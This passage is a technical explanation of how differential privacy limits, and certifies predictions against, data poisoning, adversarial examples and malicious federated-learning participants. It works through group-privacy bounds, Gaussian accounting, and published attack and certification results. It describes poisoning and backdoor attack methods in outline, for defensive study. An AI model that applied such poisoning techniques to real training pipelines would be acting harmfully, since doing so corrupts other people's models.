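Random guessing would get about half the cases right, so the guarantee is useful only in the 0.1% column at ε = 0.01, where the tree isn't much better than guessing even on clean data. In the 1% column, roughly 107 records are poisoned. On Higgs, a much larger dataset, the guarantee rounds to zero at ε = 0.01 even with 0.1% of records poisoned, because the limit on damage depends on the number of poisoned records, not their share.

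For an accurate model, bounding the error rate gives a much stronger guarantee than bounding the accuracy. If a model is right 95% of the time and kε is 0.1, its expected error can rise from 5% to at most about 5.5%, whereas the formula for accuracy guarantees only 86% accuracy. Both bounds apply to average performance, so showing that a particular prediction will withstand the manipulation requires a separate guarantee.

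### Costs when delta is positive

If the learner satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with a positive δ, the theorem requires a cost function whose magnitude is at most a known constant, C̄. Without this bound, a model that appears with probability only δ could have a loss large enough to change the expected cost by any amount. Logistic loss and squared distance have no maximum in general, so a defender who relies on the theorem must restrict the inputs and the model weights, or cap the loss.

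Take the case of non-positive costs, and let Gᵢ be the expected damage, −J, after i changed records. At each threshold a, one more change can multiply the probability of damage above a by e^ε and add δ. The thresholds run from 0 to C̄, so integrating gives

Gᵢ ≤ e^ε · Gᵢ₋₁ + C̄δ.

Each later change also multiplies the allowances already added. After k changes,

Gₖ ≤ e^(kε) · G₀ + C̄δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

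The sum in brackets equals (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). Writing c for C̄δ/(e^ε − 1) and replacing G with −J gives the theorem:

J(D̃) ≥ e^(kε) · (J(D) − c) + c.

The cost also can't fall below −C̄, so the theorem uses whichever limit is higher. In the full version of the paper, Ma and colleagues' proof of this case has the wrong sign in an exponent. It gives e^(−ε) where the step requires e^ε, and the error carries through to the last line. The theorem has the correct sign. With the wrong sign and δ = 0, the last line would imply that the largest possible damage shrinks as the attacker changes more records.

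For non-negative costs, the corresponding limit is

J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) · (J(D) + c) − c,

or zero if that is higher. Under pure differential privacy, an expected cost that starts above zero can never reach zero. With a positive δ, this theorem no longer rules that out once k is large enough. For example, suppose that the clean cost is 0.5, C̄ is 1, ε is 0.1 and δ is one in 100,000. The limit reaches zero at 86 changed records. But the limit for δ = 0 is already below 0.0001 by then, so the positive δ has taken away very little useful protection.

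### What the 2019 attacks achieved

Ma and colleagues also tried to poison private learners, and believed their attacks were the first aimed specifically at such learners. Their models were small by today's standards, but they compared an attack directly with the upper bound on damage.

The attacks targeted two kinds of private training. *Objective perturbation* adds a random term to the function that training minimises, while *output perturbation* trains normally and adds noise to the finished weights. The attack first selects k records, either by how strongly each affects the cost at the start or by how far each moves in a trial attack that may change every record. It then adjusts the selected records step by step to lower the expected cost, keeping the altered values within the range that the private learner assumes.

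One set of experiments used logistic regression, which predicts a yes/no label from a weighted sum of features, with objective perturbation at ε = 0.1. The training set had 317 artificial points. Lower values of the cost function are better for the attacker.

| Attacker's goal | Cost with 10 points altered | Cost with all 317 altered |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model wrong on test points | −0.60 | −1.79 |
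| Impose chosen labels on test points | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Reach chosen model weights | 3.43 | 1.20 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that ten altered points are too few to reduce the cost significantly. The attacks also fall far short of the theorem's limit. The two poisoned datasets behind each row differ in at most 317 points, so under the theorem their costs can differ by a factor of up to e^31.7, or nearly 60 trillion. The measured factors are 3.0, 1.5 and 2.9.

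They then used medical data on 310 orthopaedic patients, again with logistic regression at ε = 0.1. The attacker picked a patient with an abnormal spine and that patient's nearest neighbours among the abnormal cases, ten patients in all, and tried to have them classified as normal. A model that gives even odds has a logistic loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The attack brought the average loss below this under both kinds of private training, which Ma and colleagues count as success. This is fairly weak evidence of harm, because the average can fall below 0.69 without every patient being misclassified or the attack working for every draw of the noise. The effect is also far smaller than the theoretical limit, which at 100 altered records would permit an average loss about 22,000 times lower than with clean data.

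The last dataset had 1,598 red wines with quality scores. The learner, at ε = 1, was ridge regression, which predicts a number and penalises large weights. The attacker wanted the worst wine to receive a top score, and altering 100 wines, or 6.3% of the data, reduced the cost substantially. The theorem guaranteed practically nothing here, because it allows the cost to fall by a factor of e^100, a 44-digit number.

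In another test on the artificial data, with 100 altered points, the attacks became more effective as ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5. The measured cost moved closer to the theoretical minimum, but that minimum stayed close to zero, so the result mainly shows that the learner was easier to manipulate with less noise.

Ma and colleagues offer two possible reasons why their attacks did less damage than the theorem's limit allows. The theorem uses only the privacy guarantee and ignores how the particular learner works, so an analysis of that learner might give a tighter limit. Their attacks might also not be good enough. In the conference version, they write that differential privacy seems to be a substantially stronger defence in practice than in theory, which would be true only if better attacks could not close most of the gap.

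For the attacks that altered all 317 points, the learner's own equations favour the looseness of the theorem as the explanation. Without noise, the trained weights θ satisfy

λ‖θ‖² = Σ uᵢ/(1 + e^(uᵢ)),

where λ = 10 is the penalty on large weights and uᵢ is the weighted sum for point i, with its sign flipped if the point's label is negative. No value of u makes u/(1 + e^u) larger than 0.2785. The length of θ therefore can't exceed the square root of 0.2785 × 317/10, which is 2.97, whatever training points the attacker chooses. When the goal was to impose chosen labels, the attack's poisoned data gave noise-free weights of length 2.94, almost the maximum, and in the right direction. Weights of that length can't bring the logistic loss on the test points anywhere near zero, so even a much better attack would have left most of the gap in place.

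With ten altered points, the cost can fall by at most a factor of 2.7, and a better choice of points might come closer to that limit.

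## How the ceiling changes when delta is positive or noise is Gaussian

The k-epsilon ceiling assumes that δ is zero. Laplace noise meets that condition, but Gaussian noise, the usual choice for training neural networks privately, does not. Engineers tend to describe systems that use Gaussian noise by an ε and a δ of perhaps one in 100,000. A δ that small adds little to any one person's risk, but it can void the guarantee against someone who changes a dozen records.

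### The chain with delta

The proof follows the same chain of neighbouring datasets, but each link now adds δ after multiplying by e^ε. After k links,

P[M(Dₖ) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · P[M(D₀) ∈ S] + δₖ.

Later links multiply the δs that earlier ones added, as in the limit on expected damage, so the additive part, or group delta, is

δₖ = δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, it grows as follows.

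| Changed records, k | Group delta |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 |
| 5 | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 | 2.57 |

At k = 13 the inequality's upper bound on the probability is greater than 1, so it rules nothing out. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, rounds the sum up to k · e^(kε) · δ, which already exceeds 2 at k = 10. He notes in his *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy* (2017) that 1/(e^ε − 1) can replace the factor k.

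The formula stops giving a useful limit at roughly ln(1/δ)/ε records, so each tenfold cut in δ adds only about 2.3/ε records. At ε = 1, cutting δ from one in 100,000 to one in ten billion raises the largest useful k from 12 to 23. At ε = 8 and the larger δ, the formula covers only two records.

The formula is part of the problem, because applying the limits to both S and its complement at every link gives a tighter bound, as it did for δ = 0. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, an outcome that is impossible with honest data can then reach a probability of 76% after 12 changes, but 100% only after 23. No better bound is possible, because a mechanism that counts the false records and answers "yes" with exactly these probabilities satisfies the one-record guarantee. Under pure differential privacy, an impossible outcome stays impossible however many records the manipulator changes.

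Useful mechanisms also behave this way. Suppose the council asks each household to describe the cause of its flood in its own words, and publishes a count for each cause. Under pure differential privacy, it must add noise to the count of every conceivable cause, including those nobody named. If it accepts a small δ, it can add noise only to the counts of causes that people named, and publish the noisy counts that pass a threshold. With Laplace noise of scale 1 and a threshold of 11.82, a cause named by a single household appears with probability one in 100,000, so the mechanism satisfies the definition at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 for adding or removing a household.

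A manipulator wants "sabotage at the dam" to appear, though no honest household has reported it. Ten false reports put it on the list with a probability of 8%, twelve with 58% and twenty with 99.99%. Bun and Steinke (2016) observe in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* that techniques of this kind exploit the breakdown of group privacy. This breakdown lets the number of records needed for accurate counts stay the same however long the list of possible causes is.

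### What an additive allowance permits

When ε is zero, the group delta grows only linearly with the number of records changed. The mechanism that publishes each record in full with probability δ has an ε of zero, so every term in the sum is δ and the group delta is kδ. A manipulator who plants 1,000 records at δ = 0.00001 has only about a 1% chance of getting at least one published, but the planted text would then appear word for word, which could not have happened with honest data.

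Multiplicative and additive limits protect different outcomes. A factor of e^0.1 lets a one-in-a-million outcome rise to 1.1 in a million and a 50% chance rise to at most 54.8%. An additive allowance of 0.01 limits the 50% chance to 51%, but it lets the one-in-a-million outcome become ten thousand times as likely. The additive limit could therefore be acceptable for protecting a majority vote, but not for guarding against a rare disaster.

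Vadhan uses this contrast to explain why a purely additive definition fails as a privacy standard. If changing one of n records can shift any probability by less than 1/(2n), then replacing the whole dataset shifts no probability by more than 1/2, and the output is nearly useless. If the limit is higher, the definition allows a mechanism that publishes one randomly chosen person's record half the time, which is clearly not private. That mechanism is still fairly hard to manipulate. With 10,000 records, someone who alters 100 of them can change the probability of any outcome by at most half a percentage point. An additive guarantee can therefore offer some protection against manipulation even when it gives the people in the data no meaningful privacy.

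A single pair (ε, δ) also doesn't show what happens when the ε bound fails. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, distinguishes a mechanism whose protection weakens gradually, with larger failures increasingly unlikely, from one that exposes the secret completely with probability δ. Both can have the same ε and δ. The second kind is more useful to a manipulator because it occasionally gives them complete control of the output. Gaussian noise is of the first kind, and a description that accounts for this gradual weakening gives much tighter limits on the effect of changing a group of inputs.

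### Gaussian noise as a shift

Suppose the council adds Gaussian noise to its flood count, with the same standard deviation as its Laplace noise, 14.1. One false report moves the center of the bell curve from 400 to 401. The ratio between the two curves' heights is about 1.6 at a published figure of 500 and about 148 at 1,400. It grows without limit at higher figures, so no finite ε covers every ratio. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) gives this as the historical reason for introducing δ.

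People accept this drawback because Gaussian noise suits releases with many numbers. Mironov notes that it scales with the Euclidean length of the change one record causes, which is often much smaller than the sum of the changes that Laplace noise scales with. A household that can alter 100 counts by 1 each has a total effect of 100 but a Euclidean effect of √100 = 10. At ε = 0.1, Laplace noise on each count has a standard deviation of 1,414. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 100 gives a comparable limit for common outcomes, since one household can shift any probability by at most 4 percentage points, compared with 5 under Laplace noise.

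To describe Gaussian noise exactly, *Gaussian Differential Privacy* measures privacy by how hard it is to tell neighbouring datasets D and D′ apart. An observer sees the output and must decide which dataset produced it. A false alarm is deciding on D′ when the data was D, and a miss is deciding on D when it was D′. The *trade-off function* gives the lowest miss rate that any decision rule can achieve at each false-alarm rate. A mechanism is f-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets, this lowest miss rate is at least f(α) at every false-alarm rate α.

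The manipulator can read the same function as a price list. Let S be the set of outputs he wants, and treat it as the set on which the observer decides for D′. The false-alarm rate is then the honest probability p, and one minus the miss rate is the falsified probability p′. So one record can raise p to at most 1 − f(p). For an (ε, δ) guarantee, this is the smaller of

e^ε · p + δ and 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − p),

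capped at 1, which are the two familiar limits with δ included.

For Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is the sensitivity divided by μ, the limit takes a simpler form. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Then

p′ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + μ).

The limit is calculated by converting the probability to a z-score, adding μ and converting back. A mechanism that obeys this limit for every pair of neighbours satisfies *μ-Gaussian differential privacy*. Each additional changed record adds another μ to the z-score, so k records add kμ. This group rule is linear, like kε, and is exact for Gaussian noise.

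The council's Gaussian count has a μ of 0.071. The table shows how much ten false reports can raise the probability of outcomes of different rarity when both kinds of noise have the same standard deviation.

| Chance with honest data | Highest chance, Laplace noise | Highest chance, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 2.7 in a million | 26 in a million |
| 1% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 81.6% | 76.0% |

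Gaussian noise protects better than Laplace noise when the outcome was already likely and worse when it was rare. A defender worried about a rare catastrophe therefore has reason to prefer Laplace noise, even if both mechanisms distort the published count by the same amount on average.

### Growth with the square of k

Many systems state their guarantee through the Rényi divergence. For two output distributions P and Q and an order α above 1, it is

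D_α(P‖Q) = ln(E_Q[(P/Q)^α])/(α − 1).

Higher orders α give more weight to outputs with extreme ratios. Bun and Steinke call a mechanism ρ-*zero-concentrated* differentially private if this divergence is at most ρα for all neighbouring datasets and every α above 1. Gaussian noise meets the definition with ρ = μ²/2.

For k changed records, ρ becomes k²ρ. The square looks alarming next to the linear rules, but ρ is itself a squared quantity, so multiplying μ by k and multiplying ρ by k² describe the same shift. Bun and Steinke prove the rule for every zero-concentrated mechanism, Gaussian or otherwise. Rényi divergences don't simply add along a chain, so the proof uses a substitute for the triangle inequality that raises the orders. If k − 1 changes cost at most (k − 1)²ρ times the order, then adding one more change gives

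D_α ≤ [kα/(kα − 1)] · (k − 1)²ρ · [(kα − 1)/(k − 1)] + ρ · kα = k(k − 1)ρα + kρα = k²ρα.

The US Census Bureau's statisticians use this rule when one person's record feeds several rows of a table. *PHSafe* (2025), which describes the protection of a supplementary file from the 2020 census, counts a privacy loss of b²ρ when one record can affect up to b rows after preprocessing. The privacy loss for a record that reaches three rows is therefore nine times that for a record that reaches only one.

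Mironov's definition is weaker because it bounds the divergence at only one chosen order. His group rule halves the order and triples the bound each time the group doubles, so for 2^c records, a bound of τ at order α becomes 3^c · τ at order α/2^c. The starting order must be at least twice the group size. For two records, the proof gives a factor of at most 2.5, which he rounds up to 3. For 16 records, the rule gives a bound of 81τ, while calculating directly for Gaussian noise at the same reduced order gives 16τ. Much of the difference comes from ignoring the noise's distribution.

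Zero-concentrated and Gaussian guarantees have no cutoff like the one δ creates. Under them, an outcome that is impossible on one dataset is impossible on every other, and an outcome that is unlikely on one is never certain on another. This rules out the council's method of adding noise only to the causes that people named. Bun and Steinke show that accurate counts over T possible entries then need a number of records proportional to √(ln T/ρ), which increases with the length of the list.

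### One output, four calculations

A yes/no example shows how much a defender loses by converting to (ε, δ) too early. Suppose a mechanism with μ = 0.1 answers "yes" with probability 0.9 on honest data, and a manipulator wants to make "no" more likely than "yes".

The z-score of 0.9 is 1.28, and each changed record lowers it by at most 0.1. "Yes" keeps its majority as long as kμ is below 1.28, which holds up to k = 12. At k = 12, the probability of "yes" is still at least 53%.

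Suppose we instead convert to (ε, δ) before accounting for multiple records. At δ = 0.00001 the same mechanism has an ε of 0.341, so each record can multiply the chance of "no" by 1.406. Starting from 10%, changing one to five records can raise that chance to 14%, 20%, 28%, 39% and 55%. The guarantee now covers only four records. The true effect of the first record is at most a rise from 10% to 11.9%, a factor of 1.19. The factor of 1.406 applies only to outputs far out in the tail, but the (ε, δ) pair doesn't include that distinction, so the calculation repeatedly applies the tail's factor to an ordinary outcome.

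Much of this loss comes from choosing a δ small enough for privacy. The same mechanism also satisfies the definition with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0088. That δ is too large for privacy, but with this pair the chain calculation covers eleven records.

Zero-concentrated privacy falls in between. Here ρ is 0.005, and Mironov shows that a divergence of D_α limits p′ to (e^(D_α) · p) raised to the power (α − 1)/α. If we use k²ρα as the divergence for k changed records and choose the best order α for each k, the chance of "no" stays below 46.1% for nine changed records but might pass 50% for ten.

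| Description of the same mechanism | Changed records "yes" withstands |
|---|---|
| ε = 0.341, δ = 0.00001 | 4 |
| ρ = 0.005 | 9 |
| ε = 0.1, δ = 0.0088 | 11 |
| μ = 0.1 | 12 |

*Gaussian Differential Privacy* argues that such losses come from summarising the guarantee as a pair (ε, δ) too early, because the pair cannot adequately describe what happens to groups. In practice, it is better to work out the effect of k records first and convert to ε and δ last, if at all.

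### Privacy profiles

Some mechanisms have no convenient single parameter like μ. For these, analysts can keep the whole *privacy profile*, the function that gives the smallest valid δ for each ε. For Gaussian noise the profile is

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2),

and replacing μ with kμ gives the profile for k records. In the yes/no example with k = 12, the most useful point on it is ε = 0.818 and δ = 0.241. The chance of "no" is then at most 2.27 × 10% + 24.1%, or just under 47%, the same answer as the z-score gives. A δ of 24% would be absurd as a privacy promise, but it is the right figure for this outcome and this many records. A rarer outcome would call for a different point.

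*Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2018) gives the profile for Laplace noise as 1 − e^((ε−θ)/2) when ε is below θ and zero otherwise, where θ is the shift divided by the noise scale. For ten false reports on the council's original count, θ is 1. The profile is then 0.39 at ε = 0, which is the most that any probability can change. It reaches zero at ε = 1, so the pure guarantee holds there. The Gaussian profile approaches zero but never reaches it.

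The complete profile contains the same information as the trade-off function, and the profiles of several different mechanisms can be combined numerically. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* combines profiles this way to bound the effect of tampering. It also treats each combination of added and deleted records separately, since five additions can have a different effect from three additions and two deletions. A single symmetric guarantee would apply the worst-case bound to all of them.

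### Analysing k records directly

Applying the one-record limit k times gives a tight bound for plain Gaussian noise, but the bound can be far too loose for mechanisms that sample records at random. If a manipulator plants 64 records and the sampling rate q is 3%, about two of them take part in a typical training step. Mironov's rule multiplies the one-record bound by 3⁶ = 729 regardless of how many take part.

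Jiang and colleagues count the sampled records instead. If m records differ, the number j that enter a step follows a binomial distribution. Let τⱼ be the Rényi bound at order α for j differing records when the mechanism uses every record it receives. With sampling, the bound for all m is

τ(m) = ln( Σⱼ P[j records enter] · e^((α−1)τⱼ) )/(α − 1),

where j runs from 0 to m. For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ times the sensitivity, τⱼ is αj²/(2σ²). The worst case, with all m records in one step, still appears in the sum, but its weight is q^m. The order α stays the same, and m can be any whole number, whereas Mironov's rule must round 33 records up to 64.

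Jiang and colleagues prove that their bound is lower than the converted one by a factor that grows like m^0.58 when the Gaussian noise grows in proportion to m and more than one differing record is sampled on average. They put the factor at about half of m^0.58, which is nearly 6 for 64 records. They also construct two datasets for which any valid bound must be almost as high as theirs, so their bound cannot be improved much in the Gaussian case.

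They then fixed the guarantee for a group and calculated the noise each method required. One set of comparisons used 500 steps, a sampling rate of 3%, and a group guarantee equivalent to ε = 4.1 at δ = 0.00001. For Gaussian noise, the gap between the two methods widened as the group grew from 16 to 256 records. The direct analysis typically needed less than a tenth of the noise that the other method did. Its noise level was close to the theoretical minimum for the Gaussian and Laplace mechanisms, but visibly above it for randomised response with small groups.

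Adding less noise makes models more accurate. Jiang and colleagues trained image classifiers with DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds Gaussian noise at every step, while holding the group guarantee at ε = 4 and δ = 0.00001. The direct analysis and the older rule gave similar accuracy for groups of up to 16 records. From 32 records upwards, the direct analysis gave clearly more accurate models on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the neural network whose noise was set by the older rule fell to about 10% accuracy for the larger groups, which is no better than guessing.

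The lower bounds show that, even with the direct analysis, the noise must grow in proportion to the group size. Protecting a model against twice as many planted records therefore still takes roughly twice as much noise in training.

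## When a prediction provably survives k changed inputs

False records in the training data can shift the probability of every answer a model might give without changing which answer is most likely. If almost all training runs produce a model that labels a scan "healthy", most runs may still do so after a few false records enter the data. Differential privacy lets a defender calculate how many false records can be added before the most likely answer could change.

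Noise in training means that two classifiers trained on the same data can label the same test case differently, so each class has some probability of being the answer. The *prediction* here is the most probable class. It is *certified* for k changes if it stays the most probable class for every dataset that differs from the actual one in at most k records. The largest such k is the prediction's *certified radius*.

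A certificate applies to one particular test case, whatever the false records contain. A limit on expected damage is less specific, since it might allow a model's average error to rise from 5% to 5.5% without identifying which cases may go wrong. A certified prediction can still be wrong, because the model may have been wrong on honest data too. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test cases on which the prediction is both correct and certified for a given k.

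### The margin condition

Let A be the probability of the most probable class and B the probability of the runner-up, both with the actual data. After k changes these become A′ and B′. If δ is zero, the k-epsilon ceiling gives

A′ ≥ e^(−kε) · A and B′ ≤ e^(kε) · B.

The leading class stays ahead if the lower limit on A′ is above the upper limit on B′, which requires A > e^(2kε) · B. Taking logarithms gives

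k < ln(A/B)/(2ε).

Every other class starts no higher than B, so the same condition keeps those classes behind as well.

If δ is positive, the group delta δₖ weakens both limits, and the requirement becomes

A > e^(2kε) · B + (1 + e^(kε)) · δₖ.

Since δₖ is δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), the last term equals δ(e^(2kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). Solving for k gives the margin condition proved by Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*:

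k < (1/(2ε)) · ln[(A(e^ε − 1) + δ)/(B(e^ε − 1) + δ)].

If A = 0.9, B = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, then k must be below ln(9)/0.2 = 10.99, so the prediction survives any ten changed records. A δ of one in 100,000 lowers the limit only to 10.98. But δ matters more when the runs almost all agree. If B and δ are both zero, no number of changed records can alter the prediction. With a δ of one in 100,000, the formula guarantees the prediction for at most 46 changed records, even if every run gives the same answer.

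The certificate still helps if the defender's dataset already contains false records, because it covers every dataset within k changes of that one. If at most k of its records are false, the clean dataset is among those covered, and training on it would have led to the same prediction.

### What the derivation wastes

With only two classes, A′ and B′ must add up to 1, so the prediction changes only if B′ reaches one half. By Takahashi and Hiraoka's formula, raising that probability from 10% to 50% takes at least ln(5)/0.1 = 16.09 changed records, so the certified radius is 16 instead of 10.

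The first derivation certifies six fewer records than the second because it combines two worst cases that cannot happen together. At k = 11, where it fails, it allows the leading class to fall from 90% to 29.96% while the runner-up rises to 30.04%, which leaves 40% of the probability in neither class. The two probabilities must sum to 100%, so if the runner-up is at 30%, the leader is at 70%. The gap between the derivations grows as the runner-up becomes less likely. When the runner-up starts at 1%, the first derivation certifies 22 records and the second certifies 39.

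No method that uses only ε and these two probabilities can certify that the prediction survives 17 changed records, because the council's flood count can shift as far as differential privacy allows. With 17 false reports, the chance of a count above 416.1 rises from 10% to more than 50%.

With more classes, the probability that the leader lacks can be split among several rivals, and the margin condition may give the better limit. Suppose the leader has 60% and four rivals have 10% each. The margin condition certifies the prediction against eight changed records, while requiring the leader to keep an outright majority certifies it against only two. Both limits are valid, so a defender can calculate both and use the larger.

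The two-class limit also applies when noise is added to a single input instead of a dataset. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives the radius as −b · ln(2(1 − p)) for Laplace noise of scale b and a leading class with probability p. At b = 10 and p = 0.9, the radius is again 16.09, measured as the total change across the input's values.

### Pixels as records

The first use of differential privacy to certify predictions dealt with changes to test inputs rather than training data. Image classifiers are vulnerable to *adversarial examples*, inputs with small changes chosen to cause a wrong answer. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) presented PixelDP, a defence that treats an image as the dataset and its pixels as the records.

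An attacker may change every pixel slightly, so counting changed pixels would be of little use. PixelDP instead measures the size of the whole change by a norm, such as its Euclidean length, and treats two images as neighbours if they are within a chosen distance of each other. For fixed noise, doubling the distance doubles ε, which is the counterpart of group privacy. The classifier chooses the class with the highest average score over many draws of the noise. Lecuyer and colleagues prove that no change within the chosen distance alters this class if

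A > e^(2ε) · B + (1 + e^ε) · δ,

where A and B are now the two highest average scores. This is the margin condition for one change. The condition already includes δ as a gap that the leading class must overcome, so the certificate does not fail with probability δ.

The defence adds noise early in the network, where sensitivity is easy to calculate. Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so the guarantee extends to all later layers. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the researchers trained a small noisy network that reproduces its input. They placed it in front of Google's existing Inception classifier, which then needed only fine-tuning.

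PixelDP reached about 60% certified accuracy on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10 against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Ordinary accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points on ImageNet and 9.2 on CIFAR-10. A change of length 0.1 can alter one value by a tenth of its range, or many values by much less, so the certificate covered only faint alterations.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replaced PixelDP's bound with a much stronger one. *Randomised smoothing* is their name for classifying many noisy copies of an input and returning the most common answer. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, they prove that the answer stays the same for every change shorter than

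R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(A) − Φ⁻¹(B)).

At A = 0.9 and B = 0.1, R is 1.28σ, while PixelDP's formula gives 0.39σ for the same noise. No larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier, because some classifier with the same two probabilities changes its answer just beyond R. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images correctly for changes of length up to 0.5 and, with more noise, 12% for changes up to 3.0.

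Cohen and colleagues remark that their analysis does not involve differential privacy, but *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) derives the same radius R from trade-off functions, which describe a privacy guarantee more completely than an (ε, δ) pair does. A change of length r shifts the z-score of any outcome by at most r/σ. The leader's z-score is therefore at least Φ⁻¹(A) − r/σ and the runner-up's is at most Φ⁻¹(B) + r/σ. These bounds meet at r = R. PixelDP's bound was loose because it summarised Gaussian noise as an (ε, δ) pair.

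For changed training records, replacing r/σ with kμ gives the 12 records found earlier for μ = 0.1. With Gaussian z-scores, bounding both classes does not loosen the guarantee, because raising a 10% chance by one z-score step describes the same event as lowering a 90% chance by the same step.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still starts from Cohen's formula. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the argument and uses certified predictions to protect privacy. If every input within a certain distance gets the same label, someone who sees the label cannot tell which of those inputs the user submitted.

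Noise on test inputs does not protect the training data. An attacker who planted a backdoor during training may already control the classifier's predictions, and a certificate for the test image would then guarantee that the attacker's chosen label stays the same when the image changes. Protecting against this requires adding noise during training.

### Attackers who take part in training

Xie and colleagues studied *federated learning*, in which many users train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the model to some users, who train it on their own data and return their updates for the server to average. A dishonest user can falsify data or send a harmful update directly.

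The study covers two kinds of guarantee. Under *user-level* privacy, one record is everything a single user contributes. The server clips each user's update to a maximum length and adds Gaussian noise to the total. The guarantee requires an honest server, but it holds for any update an attacker sends, even one multiplied by 100, because the server clips every update.

Under *instance-level* privacy, one record is a single training example, and each user's software clips gradients and adds noise during local training. The guarantee covers attackers who falsify their examples, but not those who tamper with the training software or send arbitrary updates.

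For the main user-level tests, Xie and colleagues trained small models on three two-class tasks: telling handwritten zeros from ones (MNIST), aeroplanes from birds (CIFAR-10) and positive from negative Twitter posts (Sent140). The image tasks had 200 users and the Twitter task had 805. They started the aeroplane-and-bird model from one they had trained without differential privacy on CIFAR-100, a related set of photographs.

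Adding more noise did not always increase the number of attackers a model could be certified against. More noise lowers ε, which raises the certified radius for given values of A and B, but it also lowers the model's confidence in its answers, which brings A and B closer. The table shows both effects for MNIST. The accuracies are from the paper, and the last two columns give the largest k that each formula could certify at the paper's δ of 0.0029 if every training run agreed.

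| ε | Accuracy without attackers | Maximum k, margin condition | Maximum k, two-class bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2808 | 72.8% | 8 | 14 |
| 0.4187 | 89.2% | 6 | 10 |
| 0.6298 | 97.4% | 4 | 7 |
| 0.8694 | 98.9% | 3 | 6 |
| 1.8504 | 99.6% | 2 | 3 |

Xie and colleagues report a peak of about four attackers near ε = 0.63, although elsewhere they give about five near ε = 0.4. At the lowest ε, the margin condition could certify eight attackers if every run gave the same answer, but a model with 73% accuracy rarely comes close to that. The maximum is so low because δ, chosen for 200 users, is large. Xie and colleagues applied the general margin condition to these two-class tasks, although the two-class bound would have certified more attackers for the same models.

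Results were worse on the other tasks. On CIFAR-10, the setting that certified the most attackers, ε = 0.1451, gave an ordinary accuracy of only 64%. The best setting for the Twitter task was close to ε = 0.22, where the model was correct about 55% of the time, little better than chance.

On MNIST, at an ε of about 0.4, the instance-level guarantee certified predictions against up to about 12 false examples, and the user-level guarantee certified them against about five attackers. Each attacker could falsify all of their data, so the user-level guarantee covers far more false data despite its smaller k.

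The certified radius also varied between training methods with the same ε, because some methods produced more confident predictions. Two of the methods set the clipping length to the median length of the users' updates. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this median leaks a little information, so those methods do not strictly meet the stated privacy guarantee, and the certificates based on it do not strictly hold either.

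The paper also tested four attacks on the aeroplane-and-bird models. Two optimised the harmful updates directly, and the others used backdoors or swapped labels and multiplied the resulting updates by 100. The last column of this table gives the lowest accuracy any of them produced with ten attackers.

| ε | Accuracy without attackers | Certified accuracy, 2 attackers | Certified accuracy, 3 attackers | Certified accuracy, 5 attackers | Lowest measured, 10 attackers |
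|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3205 | 85.2% | 48.5% | 21.85% | 0.35% | 82.35% |
| 0.5346 | 86.45% | 37.75% | 11.45% | 0% | 84.65% |
| 0.648 | 87.35% | 28.15% | 4.3% | 0% | 85.1% |
| 0.7693 | 88.05% | 17.65% | 1.4% | 0% | 85.25% |

With ten attackers, the certificates guarantee nothing, but none of the four attacks tried lowered the private models' accuracy by more than about three percentage points. Under ordinary federated training, the scaled-up backdoor attack cut accuracy from 88% to 51%. Certified accuracy understated how well the private models withstood these attacks, though a better attack might do more damage.

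The margin condition uses only the final ε and δ, so it applies to any private training method but does not account for how the method works. Later certificates, including those in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, use the details of noisy training directly.

### The certificate covers a vote

A and B are probabilities over all possible training runs. The certificate therefore applies to a classifier that combines many runs, not to a single private model that a company trains and deploys. In the two-class example, one run in ten predicts the runner-up even on the original data. After 16 changed records, the leading class's probability may fall to 50.5%. It is still the most probable class, as certified, but a newly trained model could have a nearly 50% chance of predicting the other class.

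Someone who deploys a single model can still use the k-epsilon ceiling, which limits the chance of the other answer to 27% after ten changes and 49.5% after 16. Whether that chance is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. The combined classifier, by contrast, gives the same answer after either number of changes.

A majority vote combines the runs by having each model name one class and choosing the most common answer. Xie and colleagues instead average the models' confidence scores. The results can differ. If three models give "bird" scores of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.1, "bird" wins the vote but has an average of only 0.4. The margin condition covers both methods, because differential privacy limits averages of scores between 0 and 1 in the same way as probabilities. But A and B must come from the method the deployed classifier uses.

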